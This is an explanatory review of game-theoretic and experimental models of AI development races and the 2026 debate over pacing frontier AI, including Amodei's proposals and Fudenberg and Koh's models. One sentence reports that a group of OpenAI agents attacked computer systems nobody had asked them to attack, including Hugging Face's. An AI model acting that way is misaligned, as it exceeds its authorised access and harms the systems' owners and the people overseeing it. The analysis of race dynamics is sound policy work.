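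GPT-5.4-nano and the human players were unsafe about equally often, but their choices followed different patterns. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, but it barely helped predict what GPT-5.4-nano would do. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was its position in the race. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, like people, relied mostly on the rival's last move.

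People also differed from one another much more than the runs of any one model did. Grouping the first five rounds of each race by similarity produced 11 common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. The difference is less surprising given that the comparison is between 340 different people and repeated runs of a single system. Still, a simulated industry made up of copies of one model would leave out most of the variety among real decision-makers.

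In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it led or shared the lead, and in 33% when it was last. The rates for GPT-5.4-nano were 84% and 87%. GPT-5-nano's pattern fits the idea that falling behind encourages carelessness, but it reverses when the instructions describe the company's executive as fond of risk. Leaders were then unsafe 63% of the time and trailing companies 50%, probably because the companies that had been unsafe most often were in the lead.

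The same instructions had a much larger effect than anything in the race. Changing the executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk was almost uncorrelated with unsafe play (r = −0.015, p = 0.79).

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers ran their detailed comprehension test on a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race in only 22% of cases and calculated expected payoffs in only 17%. In another test, its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to 33% depending on the story told around the same rules. Larger models may well do better, but the paper does not show that the seven it compares were weighing the risks rather than reacting to the wording.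 It describes its results as exploratory and limited to the models and prompts tested.

### From players to companies and states

People who play for £2 over about nine rounds are a poor guide to how much risk a company would accept. A company has months and staff to work out its odds, and would probably notice a difference like the one between 6.8 and 59. The 90% risk did not deter players, but this is weak evidence that companies would ignore a similar danger. The game also leaves out the shareholders, regulators or voters that companies and states answer to, and the harm a disaster could do to people who took no part in the race.

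The tendency to copy a rival's carelessness is more likely to carry over to real races, since people also respond to each other's last move in many other repeated games. If companies behave the same way, one company's visible carelessness could spread to others, and so could credibly demonstrated restraint. The experiment does not show how large that effect would be outside the laboratory. The results for language models apply most directly to cases where AI agents might make such decisions themselves. They suggest that in those cases an operator's instructions could matter more than the state of the race.

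Neither study tests the main prediction of Stafford and colleagues, that a laggard gambles when it is hostile to the leader and has technology good enough to win. The players' capabilities and the value of losing were the same throughout, and players learned nothing from playing safe that would make later development less dangerous. A better test would give one player a head start at random, vary the size of the head start and the loser's payoff, and let time spent waiting lower the risk. Random head starts would also separate the effect of being behind from the effect of the habits that made a player fall behind.

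## Delays that fall on every rival equally

If only one developer stops to test its system, it risks its place in the race. If a regulator or an agreement makes its rivals stop too, that risk may shrink or disappear, depending on the form of the delay. Suppose one developer is 10 months of work from its goal and its rival is 13 months away.

| Rule | Leader arrives in month | Rival arrives in month | Gap |
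|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 13 | Leader ahead by 3 |
| Both wait six months | 16 | 19 | Leader ahead by 3 |
| Both work at half speed | 20 | 26 | Leader ahead by 6 |
| Only the leader stops, for six months | 16 | 13 | Rival ahead by 3 |

In the last row, the rival draws level after three months and spends the other three pulling ahead.

Halving both speeds doubles the gap only if the slowdown lasts until both developers have finished. If they worked at half speed for six months and then returned to full speed, each would lose three months of work. They would finish in months 13 and 16, still three months apart, as if both had paused for three months.

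With the six-month gap, the leader now has time for a test that takes five months whatever the speed of development. But if safety research slows down as much as everything else, the leader gets no more of it done than before, because the rival still has only three months' worth of work to catch up.

### Why a fixed wait changes no decisions

Suppose a rule makes every developer wait for a fixed time between completing a system and releasing it. Without the rule, a developer that completes its system at time t, while its rival completes at time u, gets

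e^(−rt) × F(t, u),

where F covers everything else that depends on the two dates, such as the system's quality, the risk of disaster and the reward for the developer's place. With the rule, it gets

e^(−r(t + wait)) × F(t, u) = e^(−r × wait) × [e^(−rt) × F(t, u)].

F stays the same because work on the system stopped at t, and because adding the same wait to both dates cannot change which comes first. The rule therefore multiplies each of the developer's possible payoffs by the same positive number, e^(−r × wait). The best completion date against a given rival doesn't change, so every equilibrium remains, with the same completion dates and order of release. This is true even if the developers have different discount rates, since each compares only its own payoffs.

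At r = 10%, a six-month delay for everyone reduces each developer's payoff by 4.9%. In the earlier example with a first-mover share of 0.9, a developer that tested alone and was overtaken lost 89%.

The result holds only if the wait postpones the whole payoff. A company that keeps earning money from older products during the wait loses only part of its income, so the wait can change its decisions.

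### Does a waiting period make systems worse?

Qi reaches the opposite conclusion about mandatory waits. In his version, a firm announces that its system is ready, a review then freezes the system's quality, and the release follows after a fixed delay. He argues that firms would announce earlier by exactly the length of the delay, so they would release worse systems on the same dates. In his example with m = 0.7, the first release comes at 0.38 without a mandatory wait. By his reasoning, a wait of 0.2 periods would bring the announcement forward to 0.18 and cut quality from 0.32 to 0.17.

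This does not follow from Qi's payoff function, which has the form used in the proof. A firm that announced at 0.18 and went first would get 0.11, but it would get 0.21 if it let its rival go first and announced at 2.40, so neither firm would want to announce as early as 0.18. Leading and following give the same payoff at 0.38, as they did without the wait, so the first release moves to 0.58 and its quality stays at 0.32. In his appendix, Qi correctly divides both sides by e^(−r × wait) and gets the original condition, but then subtracts the wait from the date anyway.

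The correction also changes Qi's ranking of policies. In his baseline, rushed releases do more harm than good, and social welfare is −0.587 without regulation and −1.144 with a wait half as long as the time to the first release. If quality doesn't change, the wait only postpones a net loss, which raises welfare slightly, to −0.576.

If firms could keep developing during the wait, it would improve quality only if it were longer than 0.38. Quality would depend on the release date, so firms facing a wait of 0.2 would announce earlier and still release at 0.38. A wait longer than 0.38 would force them to release later and with higher quality. Qi argues that any such wait would improve quality because it would delay the release by its full length, but that does not follow either. Firms would announce early, as Qi predicts, without any harm to quality.

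His conclusion could be right under other assumptions, for example if a firm has to beat a date that the rule does not move. Suppose a foreign rival is exempt from the rule and certain to release at 1.5. Without a wait, a firm would finish just before then, with a quality of 0.78. With a wait of 0.5, it would have to finish just before 1.0, with a quality of 0.63. It would still do so, since going first would earn it 0.38 and following only 0.20. A large customer's fixed purchasing deadline could have the same effect.

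Some of the reward for being first may arrive with the announcement, perhaps as money from investors. The wait then reduces the value of later sales but not of this bonus, so announcing first becomes relatively more attractive. With a bonus of 0.05 in Qi's example, a wait of two periods brings the first announcement forward only from 0.28 to 0.26. The bonus would have to be large, or the wait would have to reduce the value of sales a lot, to make the announcement much earlier.

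### Slowing down the round-based race

The proof relies on exponential discounting, which Han and colleagues' round-based race does not use. If a general slowdown doubles the number of rounds that every developer needs, it doubles W. The final prize per round halves, but the benefit that customers pay each round stays the same, so the prize gives developers a weaker incentive.

In a short race the effect is negligible. Always safe spreads when the disaster probability is above a threshold, and going from 100 to 200 rounds lowers that threshold only from 0.775 to 0.772. In a race of 2,500 rounds, where the prize and the market are equally important, a fourfold slowdown lowers it from 0.73 to 0.68. At a disaster probability of 0.70, the slowdown would therefore make safe development spread. But this works only if customers keep paying during the extra time. If revenue fell by as much as progress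 did, each round would take longer, W would stay the same, and the thresholds would not move.

A fixed wait isn't neutral in this model either. Suppose developers in a 100-round race must wait another 100 rounds before collecting the prize. Two safe developers get it after 200 rounds and two unsafe ones after 167, so the unsafe pair is 1.2 times as fast instead of 1.5 times. Without market revenue, all-safe then gives a higher payoff than all-unsafe above p = 0.17 instead of 0.33, and the always-safe strategy spreads above 0.72 instead of 0.78. The wait makes speed less valuable because the model averages the prize over all the rounds, so saving one round matters less when the race is longer. With a constant discount rate, a saved round would have the same proportional value however long the race lasted.

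### The 2026 calls for pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes the same dilemma as the models. It says that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it doesn't call for an immediate slowdown.

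The statement first had 1,171 signatories and later 1,386, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented that such a scheme would work only if it were international and could make things worse if implemented badly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Under his proposal, training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk,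 if researchers spent it on alignment. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

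Other company leaders responded within hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman also promised to let in independent evaluators (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). The leaders did not settle how much slower development should be. Two months later, Leicht (2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*) complained that nobody yet knew what pacing would mean in practice, although he preferred it to a complete pause.

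### The lead over China

Amodei's second step would delay all American companies equally, but among countries it would delay only the leader, the United States. He accepts that this limits how long the delay can be. If American companies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, he writes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. In the example above, the limit would be three months.

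He also says that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the US lead. The neutrality result supports him for rivals under the same rule, but each month of delay shortens the US lead by a month unless China slows down too.

Officials in Washington had raised this objection before the essay appeared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal would look like a bid for regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are meant to restrain. President Trump rejected pacing as a gift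 to China and on 14 September called the idea a "sick conspiracy", according to Grech. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Bessent's point is a good argument against a long American pause, but a much weaker one against a delay that is shorter than the lead or that China joins. Sacks was asking companies for a leader-only delay, the kind that hurts those companies most. Their refusal to slow down alone would therefore be little evidence of whether they sincerely want a common rule.

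Some supporters of pacing think the lead in months is the wrong measure. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company might have 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart and do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, it could halve its speed and still move at 95% of its rival's pace, so its lead would shrink slowly. Parrack also argues that China could erase a lead of a few months by stealing American models or training on their outputs, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. His argument depends on the computing advantage lasting, and he considers what would happen if export controls failed or China pooled its computing power.

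*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) questions the limit itself. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. For instance, it is unclear how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. In terms of the race models, this dispute is about how much a country loses by coming second. The smaller that loss, the more of its lead the country can give up for safety, and it might even accept losing first place in return for a large enough gain in safety.

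### Who gains from a common delay, and is it legal?

A neutral delay keeps companies in the same order, and a proportional one can increase the leader's advantage in months. This gives some weight to the suspicion that leading companies have selfish reasons to support pacing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. His objection is a reason for someone outside the industry to set the pace, not for rejecting a common delay, which can reduce risk even if the leader benefits.

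Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

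The harm to customers would depend on what the companies slowed down. If they delayed finished products, subscribers would have to wait for them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In its illustration, that share drops from 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Subscribers would get better models later but more service in the meantime. If a government imposed this limit, competitors would also not need a private agreement.

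### Waiting periods and computing caps

Amodei (2026) made his proposals more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

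A wait that recurs with each generation of models differs from a single wait before release. Suppose a generation takes three months to build, a rival is one generation behind, and no work on the next generation can begin until the wait is over. A two-month wait then lengthens the gap from three months to five. In practice, developers would keep working with their older models, so the effect would be smaller.

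In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect with a model of AI progress built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These are medians of very wide distributions, but they suggest that delaying one stage of the work can postpone the final date by much less than the length of the delay.

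Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their cap, which would limit capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid acceleration of progress driven by self-improving AI) by a year. The cap would slow some companies more than others. A company that had been using 64% of its computing power for this research would have to cut that amount by about three quarters, while one that had been using 20% would have to cut it by a quarter. The rule could therefore reduce the lead of a company that had put more of its computing power into research.

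The effect of a cap on speed might also be temporary. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In that model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length. A single cut in the amount of computing would slow progress at first, but if computing then grew at its old rate, progress would eventually return to its old rate too. The cap would then be more like a fixed wait than a permanent reduction in speed. The model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, the scenario that worries many supporters of pacing. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect caps to slow development immediately and waiting periods to have more effect in the long term. They narrowly prefer caps but would combine the two if politics allowed.

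Supporters disagree about whether any of this is enough. Lifland says making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

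A company may also be able to gain safety without slowing capability research. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that slower research gives safety knowledge more time before each new capability arrives, but also keeps the world exposed for longer at each level of danger. In his baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered that chance by at most one more percentage point for the same loss of customer services. The comparison applies to one company with an assumed budget, and people who want a longer slowdown would still find a 51% chance of catastrophe too high.

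By the end of November, the US government had done more about outside checks on AI companies than about the speed of development. At the end of September, two weeks after Trump attacked the idea of pacing, he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he welcomes a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. They could help verify a common delay, but admitting them does not slow anyone down.

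## Whether rivals can keep to a common slowdown without enforcement

No law or treaty yet limits how fast companies develop AI, so a common slowdown would last only as long as each company wanted it to. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and ask when two profit-seeking firms would choose to stop. A firm that stops in their model can never restart, whereas firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which followed two months later, can change speed whenever they like.

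### When stopping is final

The two firms in *Racing to Ruin* start level and develop at full speed until they stop. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both have stopped. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

As in the earlier example of a firm with growing profits, a firm whose rival's technology stays where it is should stop once

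proportional growth of its profits ≤ hazard rate.

The point where this condition first holds is an upper limit on how far the technology goes if two firms are level and each immediately sees when the other stops. At that point, continuing isn't worthwhile for a firm even if its rival has stopped for good, and it is less worthwhile if the rival continues. If one firm stops there, the other therefore stops too, so either firm can end the race and keep its profits safely. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms.

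The lower limit is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that when a rival is more advanced, a firm's own progress raises its profits by at least as large a percentage. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as it would if its rival had made no progress.

The next table applies one of the paper's profit functions to made-up numbers. Better technology raises the value of the market a firm serves by 10% a year. When the firms are level, getting ahead also raises a firm's market share at a rate of 10% a year. The hazard starts at 2% a year and grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year.

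| Stopping point | Profit growth there | Years of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 10% | 8.0 | 33% |
| Lower limit (lone firm) | 12.7% | 9.2 | 41% |
| Upper limit | 20% | 11.5 | 59% |

The firms would be best off stopping together after eight years, since neither gains market share while they stay level. But if both planned to do that, either could gain by carrying on alone, because its profits would grow by 20% a year against a hazard of 10%, and the other firm, having stopped for good, could not retaliate. Perfect observation therefore ends this race, but later than is best for the firms, and with a better than even chance of disaster if they reach the upper limit.

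The upper limit also depends on the danger ending when development ends. In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that persists at the level it has reached. A firm then faces that hazard whether or not it stops, so continuing costs it only the increase. It should stop once

profit growth ≤ (yearly rise in the hazard) / (discount rate + hazard).

In the example, the yearly rise is a fifth of the hazard, so the right-hand side always stays below 20%. Level firms would never want to stop. A higher but constant background danger gives them even less reason to stop, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

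### Slow news of a rival's stop

Fudenberg and Koh next assume that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses business to the one still advancing, and the danger continues.

The paper works out a case with a constant hazard of disaster, λ, that is higher than α, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits. A rival's progress lowers those profits at the rate β. The paper uses λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and a discount rate r of 0.1. If these are yearly rates, a disaster comes after one year of racing on average. The table gives the value of each outcome in years of current profit.

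| What happens | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/r | 10 |
| Both race for ever | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| One stops and the other never does | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first starts with the low value in the last row and hopes that its rival will soon find out and stop too. Against a rival that is sure to respond, stopping first is better than racing for ever if the average delay is shorter than

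(λ − α + β) / (r × α).

Here that is 15 years. With slower news, racing for ever is an equilibrium, although an immediate joint stop is one as well.

A delay in noticing that a rival has given up development is thus a weak explanation for an endless race between AI companies, which would probably notice within months. With a hazard of 12%, profit growth of 10%, a β of 5% and a discount rate of 6%, the limit is still almost 12 years. It falls to months only if firms are very impatient and the hazard barely exceeds profit growth. For example, it is about five months when the discount rate and profit growth are both 50%, the hazard is 55% and β is 5%.

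Shorter delays in detecting that a rival has stopped can still prolong a race. A firm that continues until it hears that the other has stopped ends up slightly ahead, so each would rather stop second and both hold out for a while. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the upper limit is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

### A rival that may never stop

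The calculation changes if a firm suspects that its rival will race whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", while a rational rival stops when stopping is more profitable. The next table assumes each firm thinks there is only an 8.3% chance that the other is rational. It uses the paper's rates and again gives values in years of current profit.

| Average delay before news of a stop | Both plan to stop now: stop as planned | Both plan to stop now: wait for confirmation | Both plan to race: keep racing | Both plan to race: stop first |
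|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.18 | 1.20 |

If detecting a rival's stop takes four years, a firm that expects a rational rival to stop now will do the same, since waiting for proof would take too long. With a one-year delay, waiting is the better choice. But if both firms wait for proof, neither stops, and stopping first isn't yet worthwhile, so every equilibrium is an endless race. At six months, a rational rival would respond soon enough to make stopping first slightly better than racing forever. Faster detection therefore prevents the joint stop once the delay drops below about 2.3 years, and starts to help again below about 0.56 years.

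The reversal matters little in this example. If the firms' beliefs are accurate, both are rational in only 0.7% of cases, and in the rest at least one firm races until disaster. Even with a six-month delay, the model guarantees only that two rational firms race for ever in at most 90% of cases.

With the milder rates from the previous section (a hazard of 12% and profit growth of 10%), the same reversal occurs when each firm is 60% confident in the other. Joint stopping breaks down at an average delay of about 14 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile at about five years. A six-month delay is far below both, and two rational firms would race forever at most 8% of the time. Reducing delays from months to weeks should therefore help unless trust is extremely low.

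### Choosing a speed instead of a stopping date

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh measure each firm's speed on a scale from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The hazard is positive when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, and zero otherwise.

A firm's profits again grow at rate α with its own full-speed progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The main comparison is between racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, and pacing, in which firms that are level with each other and with safety advance together at speed g. A firm that is ahead may slow down until its rival draws level.

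Suppose both firms start level with safety, and that the hazard is a constant λ whenever capabilities are ahead of it. Each firm's profits then grow at g(α − β) under pacing, with no danger, and at α − β under racing, with hazard λ. Per unit of current profit, the two patterns are worth

pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels, leaving

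**λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).**

If safety advances at half of full speed and α − β is 10% a year, both firms prefer pacing when the hazard is at least 5% a year. At 5%, the growth they give up by slowing down equals the risk they avoid.

### Three regions

The inequality shows only that firms have a common interest, because it compares two patterns they would have to follow together. Finding out whether either pattern is an equilibrium requires the separate values of α and β. If α = 30% and β = 20%, a firm that slows from full speed to half speed gives up 15 percentage points of its own profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm gets 10 points back because the rival takes less of its business, leaving a net loss of 5 points.

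| Hazard | What both firms would prefer | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% | Pacing | Both |
| Above 15% | Pacing | Pacing only |

Below 5%, pacing cannot last because a firm that races gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does. Above the upper boundary of 15%, given by (1 − g)α, racing is not an equilibrium because a firm that is ahead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

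In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. Each sees the other's speed immediately, so a firm that cheats gains no lead before its rival responds and ends up with the lower payoff from racing. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that always races. For the same reason, two firms that expect each other to race will race, although both would prefer pacing. The firms are in a stag hunt, and each needs a reason to expect restraint from the other. A public agreement might provide one even if nobody could enforce it.

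Firms may keep to a deal that is unsafe. In part of the middle region, where r + λ is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh find another equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development, each holding back while the other proceeds. Both firms earn more this way than by pacing. This is possible, for example, when α is 30%, the hazard is 10% and the discount rate is 12%.

An agreement can also come too late. If capabilities are already ahead of safety, the firms have to pause and remain in danger until safety catches up. At the same hazard and discount rate, they would accept a pause of up to 4.3 years, and a pause of that length carries a 35% chance of disaster. If safety needed longer to catch up, both would do better to race.

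### Faster safety progress and patience

When the hazard is constant, faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. At g = 0.75, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 2.5% instead of 5%, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 7.5% instead of 15%. Firms give up less growth by waiting for safety when safety progresses quickly.

The discount rate starts to matter if the hazard keeps rising as capabilities get further ahead of safety. Suppose that at g = 0.5 the hazard rises by one percentage point for each year of racing. Fudenberg and Koh summarise such a path by its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. The effective hazard is 7.3% at a discount rate of 12%, 5.3% at 20% and 3.7% at 30%. Impatient firms give little weight to the dangerous later years, so at a discount rate of 30% the effective hazard is below the 5% boundary and pacing is no longer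 an equilibrium.

A rising hazard also explains why racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost at full speed, as happens in this example at a discount rate of 20%. When safety advances faster, rivals lose less by slowing down, but racing is also less dangerous because the gap stays small.

### Hidden capabilities

A firm that can hide its progress may gain a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed lag between developing a system internally and deploying it. Only deployed systems are visible to rivals, earn money or create danger. If a firm secretly goes at full speed for a lag of L years while its rival keeps to a fraction g of full speed, it gains a lead of (1 − g) × L years of full-speed progress, and keeps that lead after its rival starts to race.

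Joint racing is an equilibrium at any lag. For hazards in the middle region, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is short enough to make cheating unprofitable. The next table applies the paper's formula to the same example (α = 30%, β = 20%, g = 0.5).

| Discount rate | Longest lag at a 6% hazard | Longest lag at a 10% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 4.1 years |
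| 40% | 4 months | 1.9 years |

Even when the hazard is constant and the discount rate r cancels out of the comparison between pacing and racing, r still affects the temptation to cheat. A firm that cheats profits early from a better product, while the extra danger and the rival's response reduce profits for years afterwards. Impatient firms therefore need to see each other's progress sooner to keep to the slowdown.

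These figures are a good argument for the embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal, if the evaluators report on unreleased models to rivals or to a body that rivals trust. Evaluators who report only to the company's management would not shorten the lag. Openness about progress helps here because each firm's restraint depends on seeing the other's, but it can lead to earlier releases in the preemption games described earlier, where firms cannot respond to a rival by slowing down.

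The assumption that unreleased systems are harmless is doubtful for AI, since one feared danger is that a company will use its own models to speed up research. If internal systems were dangerous too, a company that cheated would face the danger before earning anything from its system, which would weaken the temptation to cheat. But any cheating that did happen would put everyone at risk before anyone else noticed.

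### Unequal and more numerous rivals

The two firms have identical profit functions, but one may start ahead, and pacing then requires the leader to let its rival catch up completely. With a 12% discount rate, a 10% hazard and a leader level with safety, the leader will do this if its lead is less than about 3.6 years of full-speed progress. At a 6% hazard, the limit is about eight months. A leader with a larger lead does better by racing. The requirement to give up the lead is a serious obstacle to applying the model to the United States and China, because American supporters of pacing generally want to slow down while staying ahead.

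Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, study a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader, who stays ahead, shares other discoveries in return. Sharing technology keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise, so the bargain can hold without outside enforcement. When being ahead is very valuable, though, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

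With more than two companies, restraint by one of them may have little effect. In Gan's three-company model, a voluntary pledge to adopt the jointly best speed would not hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again. The companies choose their speed only once, so nobody can punish a company that breaks the pledge. If one of N companies slows down slightly and sticks to it, its rivals slow down too when the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times the business that each company keeps anyway, and speed up when it is less. With two companies any prize is large enough, but with three it must be more than three times that business, and with four more than eight times.

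Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about leading by example. In their model, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, competitors slow down when one company convincingly commits to slower, safer development. The different results suggest that a company should not count on its rivals to follow, especially in a crowded industry where the winner's prize is modest.

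The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also agree on how large the hazard is. If they disagreed, whether pacing could last would depend on the more optimistic firm. Suppose that when the hazard is below 5%, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. If one firm puts the hazard at 10% and the other at 3%, the second will believe it should race, and the first cannot deter it by threatening to race too. Shared evidence about the danger could therefore matter as much as the ability to monitor speed.

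### Where safety progress comes from

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety advances at the same speed whether firms race or pause. This is optimistic if researchers learn about safety mainly by studying the newest systems, as Amodei suggested when he argued that they would have learned little from a pause in 2023.

Pacing is less attractive to firms if safety progress depends partly on capability progress. Suppose safety advances at 0.1 plus 0.4 times the speed of capabilities. Safety still advances at 0.5 when firms race, but it slows when they slow capabilities to match it, and both settle at a speed of about 0.17. The hazard above which firms prefer pacing then rises from 5% to 8.3%. If all safety progress depended on capability progress, pacing would mean stopping, and the threshold would be 10%.

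Companies can also speed up safety progress by spending more on it. In the baseline of Gan's model, half of safety learning comes from dedicated research and half happens without it. He finds that racing companies offset part of any improvement by moving faster. A 25% rise in the productivity of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed. But they raise the share of computing they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

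## How a cost in time differs from a cost in money or capability

A company can often pay for more safety research without slowing down, so a cost in money need not be a cost in time. The round-based race model includes both costs, since a safe developer pays c in every round and needs s times as many rounds as an unsafe one. Changing c and s separately shows how much each cost matters.

### The same race with each cost doubled

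The next table shows the disaster probabilities above which all-safe has the higher payoff. It keeps b = 4, B = 10,000 and no detection, and starts from c = 1 and s = 1.5. Doubling s to 3 doubles the time a safe developer loses, from a third of the race to two thirds.

| Steps W | c = 1, s = 1.5 | Money cost doubled (c = 2) | Speed ratio doubled (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
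| 2,500 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | almost 1 | 0.50 |

The formula of Han and colleagues for this threshold explains the pattern. Leaving disasters aside, an unsafe developer in an unsafe pair earns more per round than a safe developer in a safe pair, and the difference is

(s − 1) × B/(2W) + c.

The term with s is what the safe pair loses by getting the prize later. In the 100-step race it is 25 a round, so a money cost of 1 or 2 hardly matters. In the million-step race it is 0.0025, so c is nearly the whole payoff difference. At c = 2, precautions use up a safe developer's entire income from customers. All-safe is better once the disaster probability exceeds the payoff difference divided by what an unsafe developer earns. In the short race with c = 1, that threshold is 26/77, or 0.34.

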